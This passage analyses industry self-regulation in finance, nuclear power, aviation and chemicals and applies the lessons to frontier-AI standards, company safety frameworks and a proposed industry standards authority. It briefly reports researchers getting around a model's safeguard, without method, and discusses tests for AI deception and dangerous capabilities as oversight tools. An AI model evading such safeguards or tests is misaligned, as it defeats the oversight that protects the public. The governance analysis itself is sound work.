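The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, along with people from government, universities and charities. As with the AIEE code and the boiler code, companies that would have to follow the rules helped write them. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which proposals the companies resisted.

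The principle on harm, as quoted by The National, is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Deployers are the businesses that use a model. If a bank's AI agent sends money to a fraudster, both the bank and the model's developer have some responsibility under this principle. It does not specify how much each should pay, or whether either should have foreseen the fraud. Such general wording would give little help to a court that used the principle as evidence of reasonable care.

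Reports differ on the principle about human decisions. Constantin writes that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, while the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that humans must always be in control. The difference matters because a company could accept responsibility for an AI system's decision even if no one had been able to stop it in time.

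Ditchley's announcement names no signatories and mentions no reporting or enforcement. Company heads had at least signed the voluntary White House accord that September. Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation", according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Ditchley says it did not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system" but to set out values and limits for judging choices about AI, which is a fair answer to anyone who expected a law. But people can use the principles to judge a company only if they know what it did, and without reporting they may not find out.

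Suppose a safety engineer at an AI company finds that a new model can help attackers break into hospital computers, and a manager wants to release it on schedule anyway. The engineer could cite the principle about caution at the frontier, and the manager could cite the principle that AI is an essential engine of human progress. The engineering codes took decades to put public safety clearly above the employer's interests, and even then a manager could override that priority, as happened with *Challenger*.

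To change what happens next, the company would need a more specific rule, such as one that specifies which test result blocks the release and who must approve any exception. The engineer would need an outside body to tell, and legal protection that applies before the harm happens. BART's critics could prove they were right only after the train had crashed. The outside body would need the power to delay the release, as boiler inspectors in some states could by withholding a permit.

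Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and similarly said that engineers had to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being ready to intervene. According to Head Topics' *King Charles warns little time to lose*, the King also hoped people would "translate principle into practice".

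*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would write technical and ethical standards for each field and police themselves, which Sharma hopes would take control over design away from companies. The history of engineering licences suggests that licensing would fail if the law exempted company employees, since they do most of the work on frontier AI. It would also need an examination that tests whether someone can build a safe model. Examiners could ask a steam engineer what to do when the water ran low, but AI researchers do not yet agree on the answers to many of the equivalent questions.

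## Industry-run regulators in finance, nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

The engineering societies had little power over companies that ignored their codes. Some industries have set up and fund stronger bodies, called self-regulatory organisations, that make and enforce rules for their members. Debates about AI often refer to two American examples: the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises stockbrokers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects nuclear plants. Airlines and government agencies work together to prevent crashes through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had much weaker enforcement, and economists have measured how its members performed.

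| | FINRA | INPO | CAST | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant | Voluntary, for airlines, manufacturers, unions and agencies | Compulsory within the trade association, but firms did not have to join the association |
| Rule-making | FINRA drafts rules and the securities regulator approves them | INPO sets goals above the legal minimum | Joint teams choose safety measures | The association wrote codes and each firm set its own targets |
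| Inspection | FINRA's examiners check firms' records and conduct | Teams visit each plant about every two years | None, but members share flight data | None, because firms assessed themselves |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Low grades, pressure from other executives and higher insurance premiums | None | Expulsion, in theory |
| Government backstop | The securities regulator can overrule FINRA or act itself | The nuclear regulator can shut a plant | The aviation regulator can make a measure compulsory | Regulators enforced the law but not the codes |

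### FINRA and the stockbrokers

In 1938 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, was four years old and too small to supervise thousands of scattered dealers. The Maloney Act, passed that year, let dealers form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. The dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it took over the supervision of brokers from the New York Stock Exchange.

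Joining the NASD was optional at first, but members gave each other discounts they denied to outsiders, so staying out was expensive. In 1983 Congress required nearly all firms that dealt with the public to join. A firm can't escape FINRA's rules by resigning, and expulsion usually puts it out of business.

When FINRA wants a new rule, it normally sends a draft to the SEC, which publishes it, takes comments, and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules. If FINRA punishes a firm, the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. This oversight largely answers the objection in *Carter v. Carter Coal* that private parties should not regulate their competitors. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the firm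 might close before any public official had looked at the case.

The NASD's worst failure involved a practice that benefited many of its own members. It ran the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used price data to show that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more. For an investor who bought and then sold 100 shares, a gap of 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents cost an extra $12.50. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police the dealers and forced it to improve supervision, on which the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years.

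FINRA's effect on misconduct is hard to measure because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside it. In a study of advisers registered between 2005 and 2015, Egan, Matvos and Seru found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many of them found work at another firm. FINRA evidently failed to keep many repeat offenders out of the industry, though it does publish the disciplinary records that made the study possible.

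### INPO after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators. President Carter appointed a panel to investigate, and the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the panel's recommendation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

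INPO collects reports of faults and warns other plants about them. About every two years it also sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who watch the staff at work and compare what they see with INPO's performance goals. INPO then reports to the company's chief executive and gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

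The public does not see the grades, but other chief executives see a ranking from best to worst at a closed session of INPO's yearly conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges lower premiums for better grades. The insurer thus benefits from detailed inspections by people who run similar plants.

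INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, for years without much effect, and could not get the plant fixed before the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), closed it. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the company to shut the plant. Early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's directors to condemn its management, which helped to remove the chairman and president within months. The plant restarted in 1989.

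INPO could also turn to the NRC, so an executive who ignored its private criticism risked a public order. By 2000, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged self-regulation in nuclear power a surprising success. The title refers to executives' belief that one company's accident could ruin them all. The plants did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to well under one by 2010, and American reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88% in 2000. But the NRC also introduced many new rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. Every plant operator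 joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely if their words stay private. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from the public. Confidentiality may well make the reports franker, but it also means outsiders have to trust INPO and the NRC to act on them.

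Both organisations missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC had just placed the plant in its best category. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that worry about the cost of a shutdown may have influenced the agency's staff. Even a backstop with strong legal powers works only if officials are willing to use them.

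### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to work towards this goal.

CAST's analysts studied past accidents, listed the events that led to each one, and proposed measures that might have broken the chain. They then estimated how much risk each measure would remove. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of the risk comes from planes flown into the ground by pilots who have lost track of their position. If a warning device would prevent 80% of these crashes and 90% of planes have it, the reduction in total risk is

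0.25 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.18

or 18%. CAST could compare this with the cost and with other measures, and its members then agreed on a plan. Warning devices of this kind were among the measures it chose. The FAA made them compulsory on most airliners by 2005, so airlines did not have to worry that a competitor would save money by leaving them out.

At first CAST mainly studied crashes, which were becoming too rare to learn much from. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled data from flight recorders and confidential reports from crews. A non-profit organisation removes the names before analysts look for patterns. Airlines and pilots share this information because the FAA has agreed, with some exceptions, not to use it to punish them.

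The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the whole fall can't be attributed to CAST. Fatal crashes were also rare, so the exact percentage is sensitive to the years chosen. Still, CAST chose its safety measures by working out which accidents they would prevent, and the kinds of crashes it targeted became much rarer. This is better evidence that CAST helped than a general improvement in safety would be.

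Sharing data does not help if nobody notices the danger in it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter had come within a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

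### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of other chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched an environmental code called Responsible Care in October 1989 to improve the industry's reputation. Such codes typically have this motive. The researcher Jennifer Nash notes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe.

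Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

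King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Federal law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, and these reports provided data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and calculated how far each plant was above or below that level.

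Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that members improved no faster than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the period, so a member could truthfully report a large improvement that the program had not caused.

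The method that allowed for lasting differences relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins but have no other effect on the plant in question. For example, pressure from neighbours of a company's New Jersey plant might lead the company to join, but it would not directly change emissions from its Louisiana plant.

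Their sample covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Emissions at all plants were falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would offset nearly four years of that decline. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the calculation. The size of the harm is uncertain, but none of these average results suggests that membership made plants cleaner.

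Membership in Responsible Care could make pollution worse if it protected a company from outside pressure. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that member plants received fewer planned government inspections than other plants, and possibly more lenient ones. If inspectors treated membership as a sign of good behaviour, they were relaxing their checks on firms that were on average dirtier than their competitors.

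### Why accidents fell but pollution did not

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. They studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms, also from 1988 to 2001, and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants each year and non-members had 1.12, but firms with more dangerous plants may have been more likely to join.

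To allow for this, they used the share of a firm's emissions that came under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A firm that had to cut these emissions anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. They argued that the equipment for cleaning exhaust air has little to do with preventing explosions or falls, so this share should affect accidents only through membership. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

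This figure is probably too high. It implies that without Responsible Care, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants each year, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. When the economists instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, about 29% of the rate members would otherwise have had. The larger estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents. A moderate reduction is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

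Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the two results to how much each improvement cost the company and how much the company gained from it. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, raises its insurance premiums and exposes it to lawsuits. Closer attention from managers can prevent some explosions fairly cheaply. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. In the boiler owners' inequality, *c* < *s* × *B*, preventing accidents had a lower *c* and a higher *s* than cutting pollution. Responsible Care may have worked as a reminder to do things that already made financial sense.

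### Outside certification without penalties

The chemical association changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie defended Responsible Care by pointing out that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, all members had to get outside certification, which critics had wanted for years.

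Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members and non-members before and after this change. They found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and reported no significant effect on accidents. A small benefit could have gone undetected, particularly for accidents, which are rare.

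A likely reason for the disappointing results is that certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a management system and followed it. A company could pass with modest pollution targets, because nobody required it to reach a particular level. Boiler inspectors had an easier job, since they could compare a plate's thickness with a number in the code and forbid the owner to run the boiler if the plate was too thin.

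### Strong rules or shared danger?

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed three features of effective programmes: pressure from government or campaign groups, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. FINRA and INPO fit this description better than Responsible Care did in the 1990s. They also cover nearly every firm that could cause the harm they are meant to prevent, while only about one chemical firm in ten belonged to Responsible Care.

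*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also uses aviation and nuclear power as its two cases. Drawing on regulatory documents, incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories, it concludes that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both industries, and it draws four lessons for AI from each. But both cases are generally considered successes, so comparing them cannot show which of their common features mattered. The chemical industry also had a consortium, with regular meetings where chief executives could press each other to improve.

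A rival explanation is that some industries suffer much more than others when one firm has an accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the industry as a whole often bears the cost of failing to regulate itself. In nuclear power this cost was unusually large. After Three Mile Island, other companies had to shut down reactors from the same manufacturer while they made changes. Since 1975 federal law has also required every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the operator's own insurance. From 1988 each owner could owe up to $63 million per reactor, or nearly $7 billion across about 110 reactors. Owners of well-run plants therefore had a direct financial reason to care whether operators at other companies' plants, such as Peach Bottom, stayed awake on duty.

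Airlines share some of this danger, because a crash can frighten passengers away from flying in general. A chemical company could lose some public trust after a competitor's accident, but it did not have to pay any of the damages. King and Lenox add that an association set up to protect an industry's reputation can try to change what people think instead of what companies do. That is harder when the industry fears a reactor accident, which everyone would hear about.

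These cases cannot fully separate the two explanations, because nuclear power had fewer companies, less competition, a powerful regulator and a large shared risk together. Responsible Care had the same members, codes and lack of penalties for accidents and pollution, so its different results for the two suggest that incentives matter. Finance is a partial exception to the shared-danger explanation. One broker's fraud does limited harm to other brokers, yet FINRA can fine and expel firms because Congress made membership compulsory and the SEC backs it. The Nasdaq affair shows that a shared interest can work against the public when members profit from the practice that needs to stop.

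The oil industry later had a chance to copy INPO. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. Two INPO leaders described the nuclear industry's experience to the presidential commission on the disaster, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission recommended a similar safety institute for offshore drilling, in addition to a new government enforcement agency. It also warned that the American Petroleum Institute could not be a reliable standard-setter while it was the industry's main lobbyist, as Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports. In 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety as part of the American Petroleum Institute.

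## Who writes standards for frontier AI

By December 2026, international and European committees, a US government agency, an industry association and AI companies had written standards or guidance relevant to frontier AI. None had produced anything like the boiler code, which set shared limits that an outsider could use to check a machine.

| Rule-writer | Members | Who decides | Speed | Could a frontier model fail? |
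|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | One vote per participating country | Review at least every five years | No, but a company could |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies of 34 European countries | Weighted national votes | Missed its 2025 deadline | Not as such, because the standards cover particular uses |
| NIST | None (a US agency) | Agency staff, after public comment | No fixed schedule | No |
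| INCITS committee on AI | Organisations that choose to join | One vote per organisation | Began its frontier project in 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI companies | The member companies | Several reports a year | No |
| Company safety frameworks | One company each | That company | Often revised within a year | Yes, if the company decides so |

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which first met in 2018. Companies take part through their national standards bodies. A draft standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

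The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its work on AI. To get a certificate, a company has to:

- decide which of its products and activities the system covers
- have senior managers set an AI policy and assign responsibilities
- set its own criteria for acceptable risk and assess risks against them
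- assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society
- go through a list of 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and record-keeping, and justify leaving any out
- audit itself, review the results and correct faults.

None of these requirements limits how dangerous a model may be. Suppose a company finds that its new model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1% to 10% (invented figures). Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to compare this result with its own criteria, choose a response and keep a record. If its criteria allow the release, an auditor can object to a skipped step but has little basis for objecting to the 10% chance.

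Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company had a working management system, but weak evidence about any particular model, especially one built later. Outside certification under Responsible Care had the same limitation.

The first review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due by the end of 2028, though the committee can revise the standard sooner. A five-year cycle is not a serious problem for rules about who approves a policy, but it would be far too slow for a list of dangerous capabilities.

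### The European committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the planned AI Act, on ten subjects that included risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The committee missed the deadline of 30 April 2025.

Experts from the national standards bodies write the drafts. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments and vote. A final vote normally follows. Larger countries' votes count for more. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part in the discussions but cannot vote. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

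The first of the requested standards, on quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025. That month the boards of CEN and CENELEC assigned small groups to finish the most delayed drafts, and let a standard skip the final vote if it passed the enquiry. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Skipping the vote saves months but gives the national bodies less chance to check how the drafters answered their objections.

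Even the finished standards would have a limited effect on frontier models, because they apply to AI systems in uses that the act treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications. A recruitment tool could fail to meet the standards because it did not keep the required records. But a general-purpose model does not become high-risk under the act just because it can find weaknesses in hospital computers. The committee's delays also support Roberts and Ziosi's advice that traditional standards bodies should leave leading-edge problems to newer and faster institutions.

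### NIST and an American consensus standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, with contributions from more than 240 organisations. NIST's staff write such documents and revise them after public comment, so companies can influence the text but have no vote. The framework groups good practice under the headings of govern, map, measure and manage, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. It is voluntary, with no official certificate and no test that a model must pass.

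The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit inside NIST, deals with frontier models more directly. The government founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. Under its old name, it issued two drafts of guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, in July 2024 and January 2025. In the drafts, it advised developers to predict and measure a model's dangerous abilities and to release the model only once they had the risk under control, but it did not set the level of risk at which a developer should stop.

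*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that government institutes of this kind are also well placed to help write international standards, because they have their own technical experts and can bring companies and governments together. It compared three possible groups: the countries that had signed the Seoul Declaration on AI, those countries plus China, and a fully global group.

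CAISI's leadership has been less stable than this role would require. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months and that Arvind Raman was due to take over. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that NIST write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. Under her proposal, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before releasing such a system. If adopted, the proposal would be a large change for NIST, which now mostly gives advice.

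In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a private committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), began work on an American consensus standard for frontier AI. It invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The standard will cover risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including help with cyberattacks and biological threats, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The announcement gave no completion date.

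The project's title, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", suggests another standard for how companies manage risk. Such a standard would be easier to agree on than a limit. But the committee could still specify which tests developers must run and how to report the results, which would at least let outsiders compare different companies' models.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the companies' own frameworks

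Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, has publicly supported the INCITS project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. The forum publishes reports on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The members run the forum and its reports are not binding, so a company risks little beyond embarrassment if it ignores a report.

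The documents that come closest to a pass mark are the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Details vary, but a typical framework works like this:

1. The company describes a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon.
2. It tests each new model for early signs of the capability.
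3. If the model reaches the threshold or comes close, the company adds safeguards against misuse and theft.
4. Senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A model that crosses a threshold fails only if the company decides that the safeguards are inadequate and holds it back. The people who make this decision work for a business that loses money if the release is delayed, and in the early frameworks no outsider could overrule them.

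Frameworks change much faster than international standards. Google DeepMind revised its framework three times in 23 months, releasing the second version in February 2025, the third later that year, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The latest revision, recorded on the page that announced the third version (Google DeepMind, 2025), added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

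This speed is useful because companies keep discovering new risks. But a company can also weaken a rule that has become inconvenient. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This might seem reasonable to a company that fears losing customers to a reckless competitor, but it also means that the least careful developer could affect the safeguards at the others. ASME's committee could also revise the boiler code, but no boiler maker could do so alone.

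ISO/IEC 42001, a formal standard, has outside auditors but no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, while companies' safety frameworks have thresholds but leave the decision to the company. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the two kinds of document to improve how companies manage frontier risks. An outside body with its own thresholds would be another way to address both weaknesses.

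### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary put two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but had to switch both models off worldwide. TechCentral reports that Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation with no rules or protocol. AI companies therefore had a commercial reason to want a predictable test before release, much as boiler makers had wanted one set of rules for every state.

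On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The body would write tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for deception and other risks from AI agents. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help run the tests that concern national security, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Industry would provide most of the money. Independent technical experts would have a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

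Benchmark scores would determine which models counted as frontier models. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. The makers of frontier models would also be expected, for example, to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

At first, companies would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". This wording sets no minimum, so a company might submit a model only days before launch, leaving little time for testing. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States. The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country. Hassabis did not explain how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Also, once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that define it), nobody can recall it.

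Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped it would be running by the end of 2026. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day, though Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". In August Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

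Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that the industry needed an outside check, but he favoured a federal agency like the FAA that could block model releases from its first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for AI legislation, including risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Hassabis's review would come just before public release, by which time the company might already have been using the model internally for months.

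### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said publicly on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed sources cited by the news site The Information.

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks had started before Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September. Later that month, the publication's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

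The companies had first wanted a federally supervised body, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create one. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Both explanations could be true, but neither comes from a named official.

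According to the same unnamed sources, the authority would have these jobs:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- deciding which organisations and people are qualified to audit AI companies.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members thought it had too few resources for the growing number of tests and wanted the authority to add more. Two bodies testing the same model could catch more problems, but a company might publicise whichever result it preferred.

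The group was also considering possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office; and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI. Its possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates. Christiano's two positions show that independent experts may be hard to find in a small field.

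As of early December 2026, there was no credible report that the authority had launched, although one website has claimed that it is already operating. It is safest to treat the authority as a plan whose design could still change.

### Comparison with FINRA

The reported plan for the authority lacks some of the features that give FINRA its power. Hassabis's original proposal was closer to the model.

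| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later for models in the US market | Undecided, with Meta and many open-model developers not expected in the first round |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first, then exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
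| Public supervision | The SEC approves rules and can overrule decisions | Federal oversight | None |

The stockbrokers' association also began with voluntary membership, but member discounts gave firms a financial reason to join from the start. Hassabis expects developers to take part for the prestige of being tested. Prestige might attract a company that wants to look like a leader, but one with a worrying model has little to gain from the test.

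Customers could give developers a stronger incentive, as city inspectors did for the Underwriters Laboratories label. If banks, hospitals and government departments bought only models that had passed the authority's tests, developers could not easily ignore the tests. AI companies could also hold each other to them. Google and Microsoft, for instance, could require a model to pass before it is sold through their cloud services.

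Without public supervision, members may also hesitate to use such pressure. Competitors who agree to delay their products or shut out a rival's could break antitrust law. In *United States v. NASD* (1975), the Supreme Court shielded some of the brokers' restrictions on sales from antitrust law, partly because the SEC had the power to supervise them. The authority would have no such supervisor under the reported plan, so Congress or the antitrust agencies would probably have to permit an industry-wide slowdown first.

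Smaller companies already suspect that the authority would serve its founders. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for rules but objected to who would write them. Hassabis proposed that a majority of board members be independent, which would partly address this objection, but it is unclear whether the three companies have kept his proposal.

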